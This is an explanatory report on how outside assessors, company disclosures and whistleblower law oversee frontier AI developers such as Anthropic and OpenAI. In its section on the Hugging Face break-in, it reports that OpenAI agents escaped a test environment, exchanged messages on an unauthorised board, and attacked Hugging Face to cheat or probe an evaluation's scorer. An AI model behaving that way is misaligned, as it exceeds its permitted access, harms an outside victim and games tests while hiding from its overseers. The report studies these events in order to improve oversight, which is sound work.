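The dates explain some of the differences. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training two unreleased models, Model 3 and Model 4, between August and October. METR's October estimate could therefore draw on models that Anthropic did not yet have on 15 July.

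The staff's answer of 12 is also compatible with an overall speedup of about 2 times. Suppose AI makes people 12 times faster at tasks that used to take 55% of the time needed to build a better model, but doesn't speed up the other 45%, such as waiting for a training run. Those tasks then take about 5% of the original time, so the whole process takes about 50% as long. The staff answered by reacting to a question on Slack, a workplace chat service, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. A few months earlier, when the staff were using a weaker model, their answers averaged about half as much.

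People may overestimate their gains from AI tools. In a survey by METR (2026), participants typically thought that the tools made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt the size of these estimates.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much coding agents raise a researcher's output without asking people for their impressions. He used Anthropic's announcement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If the code was as good and as concise as before, several standard economic models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and the assumption about quality is a large one. A researcher's output also differs from the company's progress, because a researcher can run more experiments without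 any of them succeeding.

The threshold depends on definitions. Anthropic's rule has two conditions, according to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

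METR compared recent progress with an average over 19 months, and Anthropic may have had a slow stretch before late 2025. Suppose scores rose by an average of 10 points a year in that period, by 12 in the fastest earlier stretch, and by 19 now. METR's method would give 19/10, or 1.9, but the rule would give only 19/12, or about 1.6. It also matters whether AI must account for the whole doubling. If AI caused 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, its contribution alone would bring the factor to only 1.72.

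Cotra concluded from METR's report that the models had already crossed the threshold. In the same week, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's range was wide enough to make both statements defensible, so the disagreement is mostly honest uncertainty. But Anthropic defined the threshold and also decides when its models have met it, so it can resolve each unclear point in its own favour.

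Anthropic might want to shade the number either down or up. A low figure avoids new obligations under its policy, while a high one may impress investors who hope AI will soon build better AI. Readers comparing the company's statements should therefore consider the audience for each.

A further problem with Anthropic's research automation index is that the company used its own models to make the ratings. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "led" under 1% of its AI research in February and 26% in August. A model may misjudge who led a piece of work, and a second model from the same company may repeat the mistake. If the rater had always credited Claude with a tenth of the work that people led, the index could not have been below 1% in February. A constant error like this therefore explains almost none of the rise, but a change in the rating model,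 or in how staff described their work, might explain more of it. Anthropic could test this by having people outside the research teams rate a random sample without seeing the model's answers. The check matters because other people build on the index. Mowshowitz, for example, quotes a forecast that extends its trend to Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027.

### Anthropic's reply

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded to METR the day it published its conclusions. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of them matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. As the company's Responsible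 Scaling Officer, McCandlish is one of the two people who decide whether its risk assessments are adequate.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

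That is a reasonable argument for keeping a training method secret, but it doesn't make the published conclusion easier to verify. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic's agreement with METR adds only a little support, because both had seen the same data and many of the measurements were Anthropic's own. But it counts against the idea that the company was trying to hide the speed-up, because by November its safety chief was publicly accepting much of a finding that was less comfortable for the company than its August statement.

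### Who noticed the Hugging Face break-in

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim reported it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Fortune's coverage, both from August, give these dates:

- From 11 to 13 July, the agents attacked Hugging Face.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
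- On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them.
- On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, published reports.

OpenAI thus took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own systems. These dates suggest that the company did not yet have a finding to pass up, rather than that a manager softened or withheld a warning, so even a candid reporting line would not have helped. People outside noticed the effects first, as with the missing meat in Soviet shops.

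The accounts also differ in emphasis. OpenAI had acknowledged that two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

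OpenAI's "two models" and METR's "700 agents" can both be true, because a developer can run many copies of one model at the same time. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's figure would probably imagine a much smaller event, and would not learn that the agents had worked together.

METR and OpenAI also described the agents' motive differently. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI's word "cheat" could cover either motive, since an agent that understands the scorer may be able to get a high score without doing the task. Inferring a motive from thousands of messages takes some judgement, so this difference is better evidence of uncertainty than of distortion.

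### Faults a company reports against itself

Anthropic's August report also admitted a gap that, as far as the published accounts show, no outsider had forced it to disclose. The company first released models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but the classifiers did not run on conversations with its contractors until April 2026. These unscreened conversations numbered 133 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

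After Anthropic discovered the gap, it raised its past risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though still to no higher than "low", ai.rud.is reports. Its earlier assessment had therefore been too favourable, apparently because nobody who wrote it knew about the gap. Finding the gap required checking where the classifiers were actually running.

The number of conversations doesn't show how much harm the gap could have done. If one in ten million came from somebody seriously seeking a weapon, that would be about 13 conversations. The true rate could easily be zero, because Anthropic had chosen these people to work for it and they weren't anonymous.

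The admission is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes reports against its own interest. Suppose a candid company would disclose a fault like this 90% of the time, and a selective one 45%. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now put the chance that the company is candid at 67%. Mowshowitz reacted similarly. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected Anthropic to disclose them publicly.

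But this fault was fairly easy to admit, because Anthropic had already closed the gap and disclosing it did not delay a launch. Most journalists covering the 186-page report led instead with the news that Anthropic had raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Raising the rating was also against Anthropic's interest, and is probably better evidence of its candour than disclosing the classifier gap, because it concerned a risk that Anthropic had not fixed.

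The company disclosed this in its next regular risk report, about four months after the gap closed. A fixed reporting schedule makes it harder for a company to hide bad news entirely, but it also gives the company an acceptable reason to delay disclosing it.

### What staff told Axios

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about unreleased models. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some thought the companies could fix the problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* adds that several employees feared executives would put profits before safety and felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

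OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when doing so hurt it. Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen its security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. That delay is better evidence than the promises, because the company presumably gave something up for it. But IBTimes UK found no answer from executives to the specific charge that they would choose profits over safety.

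The sources had some reason to keep quiet. Many AI company staff own shares that could lose value after bad publicity, and three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed say their former colleagues are afraid to speak. But unnamed sources can exaggerate with little risk to themselves, and reporters are more likely to hear from worried employees than from contented ones. Two dozen sources at two large companies can show that the worry exists, but not how common it is.

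"Out of touch" could mean that warnings are not reaching the executives, in which case the reporting line has failed. It could also mean that the executives have read the same findings as their staff but disagree about how dangerous they are or what to do. Anthropic's public statements fit the second explanation better. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within a year, and the company listed "existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus. Amodei has evidently heard that the technology could be dangerous, though he may still not know about a particular test that went badly.

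Feynman could show how much NASA's managers and engineers disagreed because both groups had given him a number for the same risk. The coverage of the Axios report contains no such pair of estimates. A developer could produce one by asking its researchers and executives, separately and anonymously, how likely a given model is to escape the company's control. A large gap would give the board a specific disagreement to investigate, though it would not show which group was right.

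## The terms on which outsiders examine AI developers

Anthropic let METR read both its private and public risk reports and write about the difference. Without that permission, METR could not have reported that the private one was less confident. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant such access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The pollution auditors in Gujarat could measure the waste water themselves, but most of the evidence about an unreleased AI model is on the developer's computers, so the contract has to settle much more than who hires the assessor, including what the assessor may see.

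Six terms largely decide whether an assessor is independent of the company's reporting line. In the pathogen example, they might work like this:

- Who chooses the questions: if the company asks only whether its filters block dangerous requests, the assessor has no reason to look at how the team graded the test.
- Who pays: an assessor who hopes for another contract has a reason to write "minor".
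- What the assessor can see: the final scores won't reveal an earlier run that came out worse.
- Whom the assessor can interview: the researcher could mention that run in a minute, but perhaps not with her team lead in the room.
- Who edits the report: a company that has to approve it can wait until the wording gets milder.
- What the assessor can say about the edits: if the assessor can't mention a deletion, readers won't know that anything is missing.

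Good terms on one point don't make up for bad terms on another. For example, an assessor who can open every file but needs the company's permission to publish may help the company a great deal without helping anyone else.

### How much an auditor takes on the company's word

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) by how much confidence their findings deserve. At the lower levels, the auditor has to take more on the company's word.

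| Level | What the auditor takes on the company's word | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information. The findings mostly concern one particular system | The best current practice, and the recommended starting point for all of the most capable AI |
| AAL-2 | Less, because the auditor sees more private information and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
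| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still about the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Nothing important. The auditor can rule out any deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

At the first level, an auditor of the pathogen test might rerun it but trust the company's claims that this is the model it plans to sell and that there were no other runs. At the second level, the auditor might also read the logs and interview the researcher. At the fourth, the auditor would have to establish that nobody had deleted a log or kept a second set of logs, which is very hard while the company controls the computers. For now, even the best available audit leaves a determined company some ways to deceive its auditor.

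The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that would probably get more work if developers followed its advice. The paper's scale is still useful, because an auditor who uses it has to state how much of a conclusion depends on trust.

### What the companies promised

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in showed how much outside investigators depend on access. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They noticed gaps in the records and received a more complete set only on the last visit. They had so much material that AI agents did a lot of the analysis, although they considered the agents' judgement much worse than a human researcher's. METR said in July 2026 that a full investigation of such an incident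 could take weeks or months. Investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, The Decoder reports.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access".

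That month, evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. They also argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

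In private, the companies asked for more control than their promises suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this wasn't true of all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. But it confirmed it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

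### What each assessor got

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October, and Reuters summarises them in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI followed on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes much of what OpenAI and its assessors announced.

| Developer and assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
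| Anthropic: METR | Assess the company's risks, incidents and practices | Six staff, who can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | No veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can question them publicly |
| Anthropic: SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Limited to that review | Needs Anthropic's approval |
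| Anthropic: Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Test models' abilities, weaknesses and behaviour | Still under discussion in October | Still under discussion in October |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff | OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
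| OpenAI: METR | Look for misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and test the monitoring of models | Model versions and records from that run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Find gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
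| OpenAI: Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI hasn't defined further | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings public |

METR has by far the best terms at Anthropic. Its arrangement there probably comes closest to AAL-2, since METR can examine the company's practices as well as its models. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR's staff as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. However, Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR, while UA.News says Anthropic can remove them from METR's reports. The difference matters because an assessor who has seen the architecture can take it into account without publishing it.

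Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners. Anthropic also gave SecureBio the lowest of three tiers of access and said it would consider expanding that access after the current review. SecureBio therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic until then.

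Accenture's position is the hardest to reconcile with the evaluators' letter. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. An unwelcome report from Faculty could therefore damage a business relationship worth much more to Accenture than the assessment. Accounting firms that sold consulting to the companies they audited were in a similar position. These ties don't show that Faculty will soften its findings. Its chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

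OpenAI's assessors have narrower access than Altman's promise suggested. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, adds in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team and chooses which staff the team can speak to. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed.

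A narrow scope can still be unbiased. OpenAI chose which training run METR would examine, but it chose the largest, a sensible rule that is not easy to exploit. METR can set its own priorities within that run. A more serious omission is that the four assessors will examine models, tests and monitoring, but none has the task of checking whether OpenAI's internal reports match what its staff found. If a team lead softens a result on its way to the Safety Advisory Group, an assessor might discover this only by chance.

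Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks much like contract work, and the main readers of its findings will be the researchers whose models it studies.

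OpenAI says in its defence that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz was glad the assessments were happening but judged that they didn't meet Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. He has a grievance against OpenAI, but he had also been its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, so he knows better than most what such a team needs.

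### Apollo's two conditions

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". This condition protects Apollo's conclusions better than the evidence for them, because the word "simply" still allows OpenAI to request the removal of unfavourable information that is also confidential. If Apollo found that a secret training method had rewarded a model for deceiving people, OpenAI could ask it to delete the details of the method without mentioning that they were embarrassing. Apollo could then explain how the deletion affected its conclusions and readers' ability to check them.

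Under the second condition, Apollo can publish what employees say in these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it in an *attestation* or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to give an attestation, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions.

There is a reasonable case for this condition, because an employee may be wrong or may be repeating a rumour, and OpenAI would be taking a risk if it officially confirmed something false. But the condition is most restrictive where documents are least useful. Suppose the team lead in the pathogen example told the researcher in a corridor to write "minor", and there is no log of the conversation. The researcher can describe it to Apollo, but Apollo can't publish her account unless the company she is criticising confirms it.

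Apollo's right to report a refusal gives OpenAI a reason to confirm true statements, but only if refusals are rare. Suppose Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm 100 statements, 20 of which describe real failings, and OpenAI refuses to confirm 16 of those 20. If it also refuses four of the 80 harmless statements, 80% of its refusals concern real failings. If it instead refuses 32 of the harmless ones, citing confidentiality, only a third do, and readers can't conclude much from any one refusal. A company could therefore make its refusals uninformative by refusing often.

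Apollo also has to work from a list of OpenAI-approved employees. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, but an employee with something awkward to report would still risk the company finding out that she had approached them. At Anthropic, staff can treat METR's team as colleagues, so the first conversation should be much easier.

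### Conclusions without their evidence

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR said the companies could approve which private evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control over the rest.

This is a useful protection, because a company that can remove only evidence can't make an assessor write "minor" instead of "meaningful". But even a company acting in good faith can make a conclusion look less well supported than it is. Suppose an assessor has ten pieces of evidence about the pathogen model, six alarming and four reassuring. The alarming ones describe how the model helped, which could be dangerous to publish, so the company removes five of them. Readers then see one alarming item and four reassuring ones beneath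 a conclusion that the risk is serious, and could fairly wonder how the assessor reached it.

How much readers lose has varied a great deal:

- For METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, it removed details of a checklist, some long extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Lucas Sato, who answered readers' questions about the report, said none of this had affected its conclusions.
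- Reviewing Anthropic's pilot report that October, METR (2025) judged that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately.
- In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary. The two organisations couldn't disclose OpenAI's redactions separately, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.
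- In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the company removed most of the best evidence.

The last case is a reason for caution about the phrase "narrow redactions". Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, but if those include the best evidence, even a few redactions can take out most of what a reader needs. METR's estimate of the speed-up, for example, was much lower when it included other developers' models. Readers know that this choice mattered because METR could publish both numbers. If Anthropic had been able to remove one of them, the other would have looked much more certain.

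An assessor can partly make up for redactions by judging them in public. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR (2026) considered how much Anthropic had removed and whether its stated reasons were good. Readers can therefore rely on METR's judgment of the redactions rather than on Anthropic's word alone. They had less assurance about the summer's monitoring test, because METR and Redwood couldn't say what was missing, though the two organizations said they expected more openness in future.

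A company can also influence a report without removing anything. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI commented on it. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, the report had lost nothing important to their conclusions. But they also acknowledged keeping in mind, as they drafted and edited, that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. That acknowledgement is some of the best evidence that dependence on access affects what assessors write. No rule about redactions would have prevented this effect, because METR and Redwood made those choices themselves.

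Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their access "comes at a cost". An assessor would have less reason to worry about this if the AI developer couldn't turn them away next time.

### Why a developer might fairly refuse

Developers have secrets worth protecting. They told evaluators that staff working in their offices might take proprietary information to rivals, and both companies could lose a lot if that happened shortly before a share sale. Someone who works at two developers could also pass on a training idea by accident. The companies have therefore discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

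Both measures have drawbacks. An employee is less likely to criticise her manager while another employee listens. Few organisations can do this work, so banning whole organisations from serving two developers would leave even fewer to choose from. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a separate team for each developer seems a better solution.

Every outsider with access is another target for thieves. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's internet-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Still, an organisation that holds several developers' secrets would be an attractive target, so a developer can reasonably insist that its most sensitive files stay on its own premises. METR and Redwood accepted this condition for the monitoring test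 and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

Evaluators need some secrecy too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that researchers have often overlooked the evaluator's privacy while worrying about the developer's. If a developer can read an evaluator's test questions, for example, it could train a model to answer them well without making the model safer.

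Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to protect secrets without giving up the audit. A few members of the team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise files too sensitive to share. The auditor could publish a redacted report but send the full one to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator. Sending the board the full report would help most with the reporting line, because directors would receive an account of the pathogen test that no manager had edited, without competitors learning anything from it.

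A developer's need for secrecy can justify removing a training method from an outside assessor's report. It is a weaker reason to stop the assessor from saying that something is missing, because a rival would learn very little from that. It does not justify letting the assessor have other business with the company.

### What the law requires

European law sets the most detailed rules that Kodama and Chen describe. An evaluator testing a model under the EU's Code of Practice should have enough computing power, documentation and access. Access may include the model's written reasoning and a version with few safeguards, where this is compatible with security. The Code recommends at least 20 business days of access before a release. Companies have been expected to follow it since August 2025. Kodama and Chen, writing in January 2026, gave August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Developers that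 haven't signed the Code, such as Meta, have to show in some other way that they comply with the underlying law.

Twenty business days is much longer than the six days METR and Redwood spent at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. But the Code's access rules are about testing a model, so an evaluator could have everything they list and never see what the researcher told her team lead.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its published safety framework how it works with third parties. Altman promised "employee-like access" in a social media post. If OpenAI put that promise in its framework, California could fine the company for breaking it, although OpenAI could presumably revise the framework later.

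New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is quite similar to California's law. It requires a more detailed framework and gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a serious incident. Public authorities should therefore learn of incidents sooner, but the reports will still come from the developers.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers outside assessment more directly but has no legal force. President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed it at the end of September 2026. The companies' pledges include working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The one-page document doesn't specify how the assessor should work. A company could probably satisfy it with any of the arrangements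 in the table, including the one with Accenture. OpenAI presented its November agreements as supporting its commitments under the Accord and, as Mowshowitz noticed, didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

Government investigators don't depend on a company's goodwill in the same way. The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of the industry. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, claiming that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. Nobody has yet proved these allegations. But a court can order a company to hand over internal messages and can question its staff under oath, including those who are not on an approved list.

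## Whether insiders can go round the chain

A court can question an AI developer's staff only after somebody, often an employee, gives it a reason to look. *Whistleblowing* is when an insider discloses wrongdoing or danger through a channel that bypasses the ordinary reporting line, such as the board, a regulator or the press. In the pathogen example, the researcher might consider it if she learned that her word "meaningful" had become "minor" by the time the report reached the chief executive.

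### How often employees expose fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales identified who first revealed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. By their count, employees revealed about 17%, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7%.

Employees thus did better than the auditors, whose job was to check the accounts. But the sample contains only frauds that came out. If about two-thirds of frauds never come out, as the three economists later estimated, employees exposed perhaps 6% of the total. The figure is rough because the two studies define fraud slightly differently. It also leaves out employees who got a problem fixed quietly inside the company.

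Of the employees who spoke up and whose names became public, 82% said that their company had fired them, pushed them into leaving or changed their duties significantly. These are the employees' own accounts, and a few may have been in trouble at work already. But they had exposed something serious enough that their companies were sued, so people with weaker evidence can hardly expect better treatment.

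Money seems to make employees more likely to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, an American who knows that a company has cheated the federal government can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. The law matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. That gap is large, though the number of cases is small and health care may differ in other ways, such as how easily a nurse or billing clerk can spot a false claim.

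The SEC has run its own reward scheme since Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. It pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. In several annual reports, the SEC said that roughly four in five of the insiders who won awards had first raised the matter inside the company, or knew that a supervisor or compliance officer was already aware of it. That figure may include people who never complained internally themselves, and it covers only those whose tips led to a successful case. Still, it suggests that most of them went to the government only after the ordinary reporting line had failed to act.

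### How pilots report their own mistakes

Whistleblowing normally means accusing somebody, but American aviation also has a system that lets people report dangers, including ones they caused themselves, without accusing anyone.

On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. Their airline warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

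The FAA set up a scheme for reporting such near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works roughly like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin attendant sends NASA an account of something unsafe, with a name and a phone number.
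2. NASA's analysts may call for more detail. They then send back the strip of the form that identifies the reporter, and remove identifying details before adding the account to a public database.
3. The FAA doesn't use the report against the person who sent it. If it learns of the same breach in another way, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension as long as the breach was inadvertent, the person reported it within ten days, and the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the past five years.
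4. Accidents and crimes get no protection, and NASA passes those reports on with the names attached.

The system collects around 100,000 reports in a typical recent year, but nobody can use them to measure how often something goes wrong, because reporting is voluntary and immunity gives some people more reason to report than others. Once NASA has removed the reporter's name, nobody can check the story. The reports also contain only what people noticed. Before the first 737 MAX crash, pilots could not have named MCAS in a report, because Boeing hadn't told them it existed.

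The Dallas Morning News found in March 2019 that several American pilots had complained to NASA about the MAX after that crash. One captain called the flight manual "almost criminally insufficient". The FAA grounded the aircraft only after the second crash. NASA can send out alerts but can't order anyone to act on them.

An AI version would face two further problems. First, the government can promise a pilot immunity because it would otherwise impose the penalty itself, but the researcher in the pathogen example fears her employer. A neutral office could protect her only if a law also stopped the employer from retaliating. Second, removing her name might not hide her. Thousands of pilots could report a confusing approach to Dulles, but perhaps five people could report one unreleased model's score on one pathogen test.

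### What the law protects

Ordinary American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report lawbreaking, which makes it a poor fit for AI. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the dangers that worried OpenAI staff in 2024 weren't illegal yet.

California's SB 53 partly closes this gap. Since January 2026 it has protected employees of the most advanced developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It must also involve weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes by a model acting without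 meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

The researcher in the pathogen example is covered, since assessing such risks is her job. A product engineer who came across her results by chance probably isn't, and nor is a contractor. The researcher would still have to show that she had reasonable cause to think the danger substantial, and she and her team lead disagree about exactly that. But the Act also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading public statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If the softened wording went into the system card, she might be able to report that as a breach.

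Protection also depends on who receives the report. SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, to a superior, or to a colleague in a similar safety role who has authority to look into the problem. Journalists and outside safety groups aren't on that list. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the reporter monthly, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, leaving out any officer or director whom a report accuses.

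If an employee sues for retaliation, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even without the report. Retaliation is hard to prove from outside, so this shift in the burden of proof may help her more than anything else in the Act.

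European law covers more people. From 2 August 2026, the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants and others with a working relationship. It also protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. The European AI Office, which supervises the largest models, opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025. A researcher in Paris or Dublin could benefit from both the directive and the tool. A researcher in San Francisco can also send a report to the AI Office, but if her Californian employer then fires her, it is much less clear that European law can help.

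The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it was still pending on 5 November 2026, after he had tried to fast-track it in late September. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, even if no law is broken. Its prospects are uncertain, as *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to pass binding AI safeguards as stalled in Congress that month.

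A different bill, the FRONTIER Act, could affect the protection Californians already have. A sponsor's office told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Whether SB 53's rules on retaliation would survive depends on the bill's final wording.

Drafting details like this have mattered before. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected breaches of securities law, and the company fired him. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Act protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC, which Somers had not done. An older law protects people who complain internally about securities fraud, but gives them only 180 days to file and offers smaller payments.

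If four in five successful informants raise a problem inside the company first, the ruling leaves them without Dodd-Frank's protection during that time, when the company already knows who is complaining. An employee who has taken legal advice therefore has reason to report to the SEC at once. SB 53 avoids the problem by protecting reports to a superior, as does Grassley's bill as introduced.

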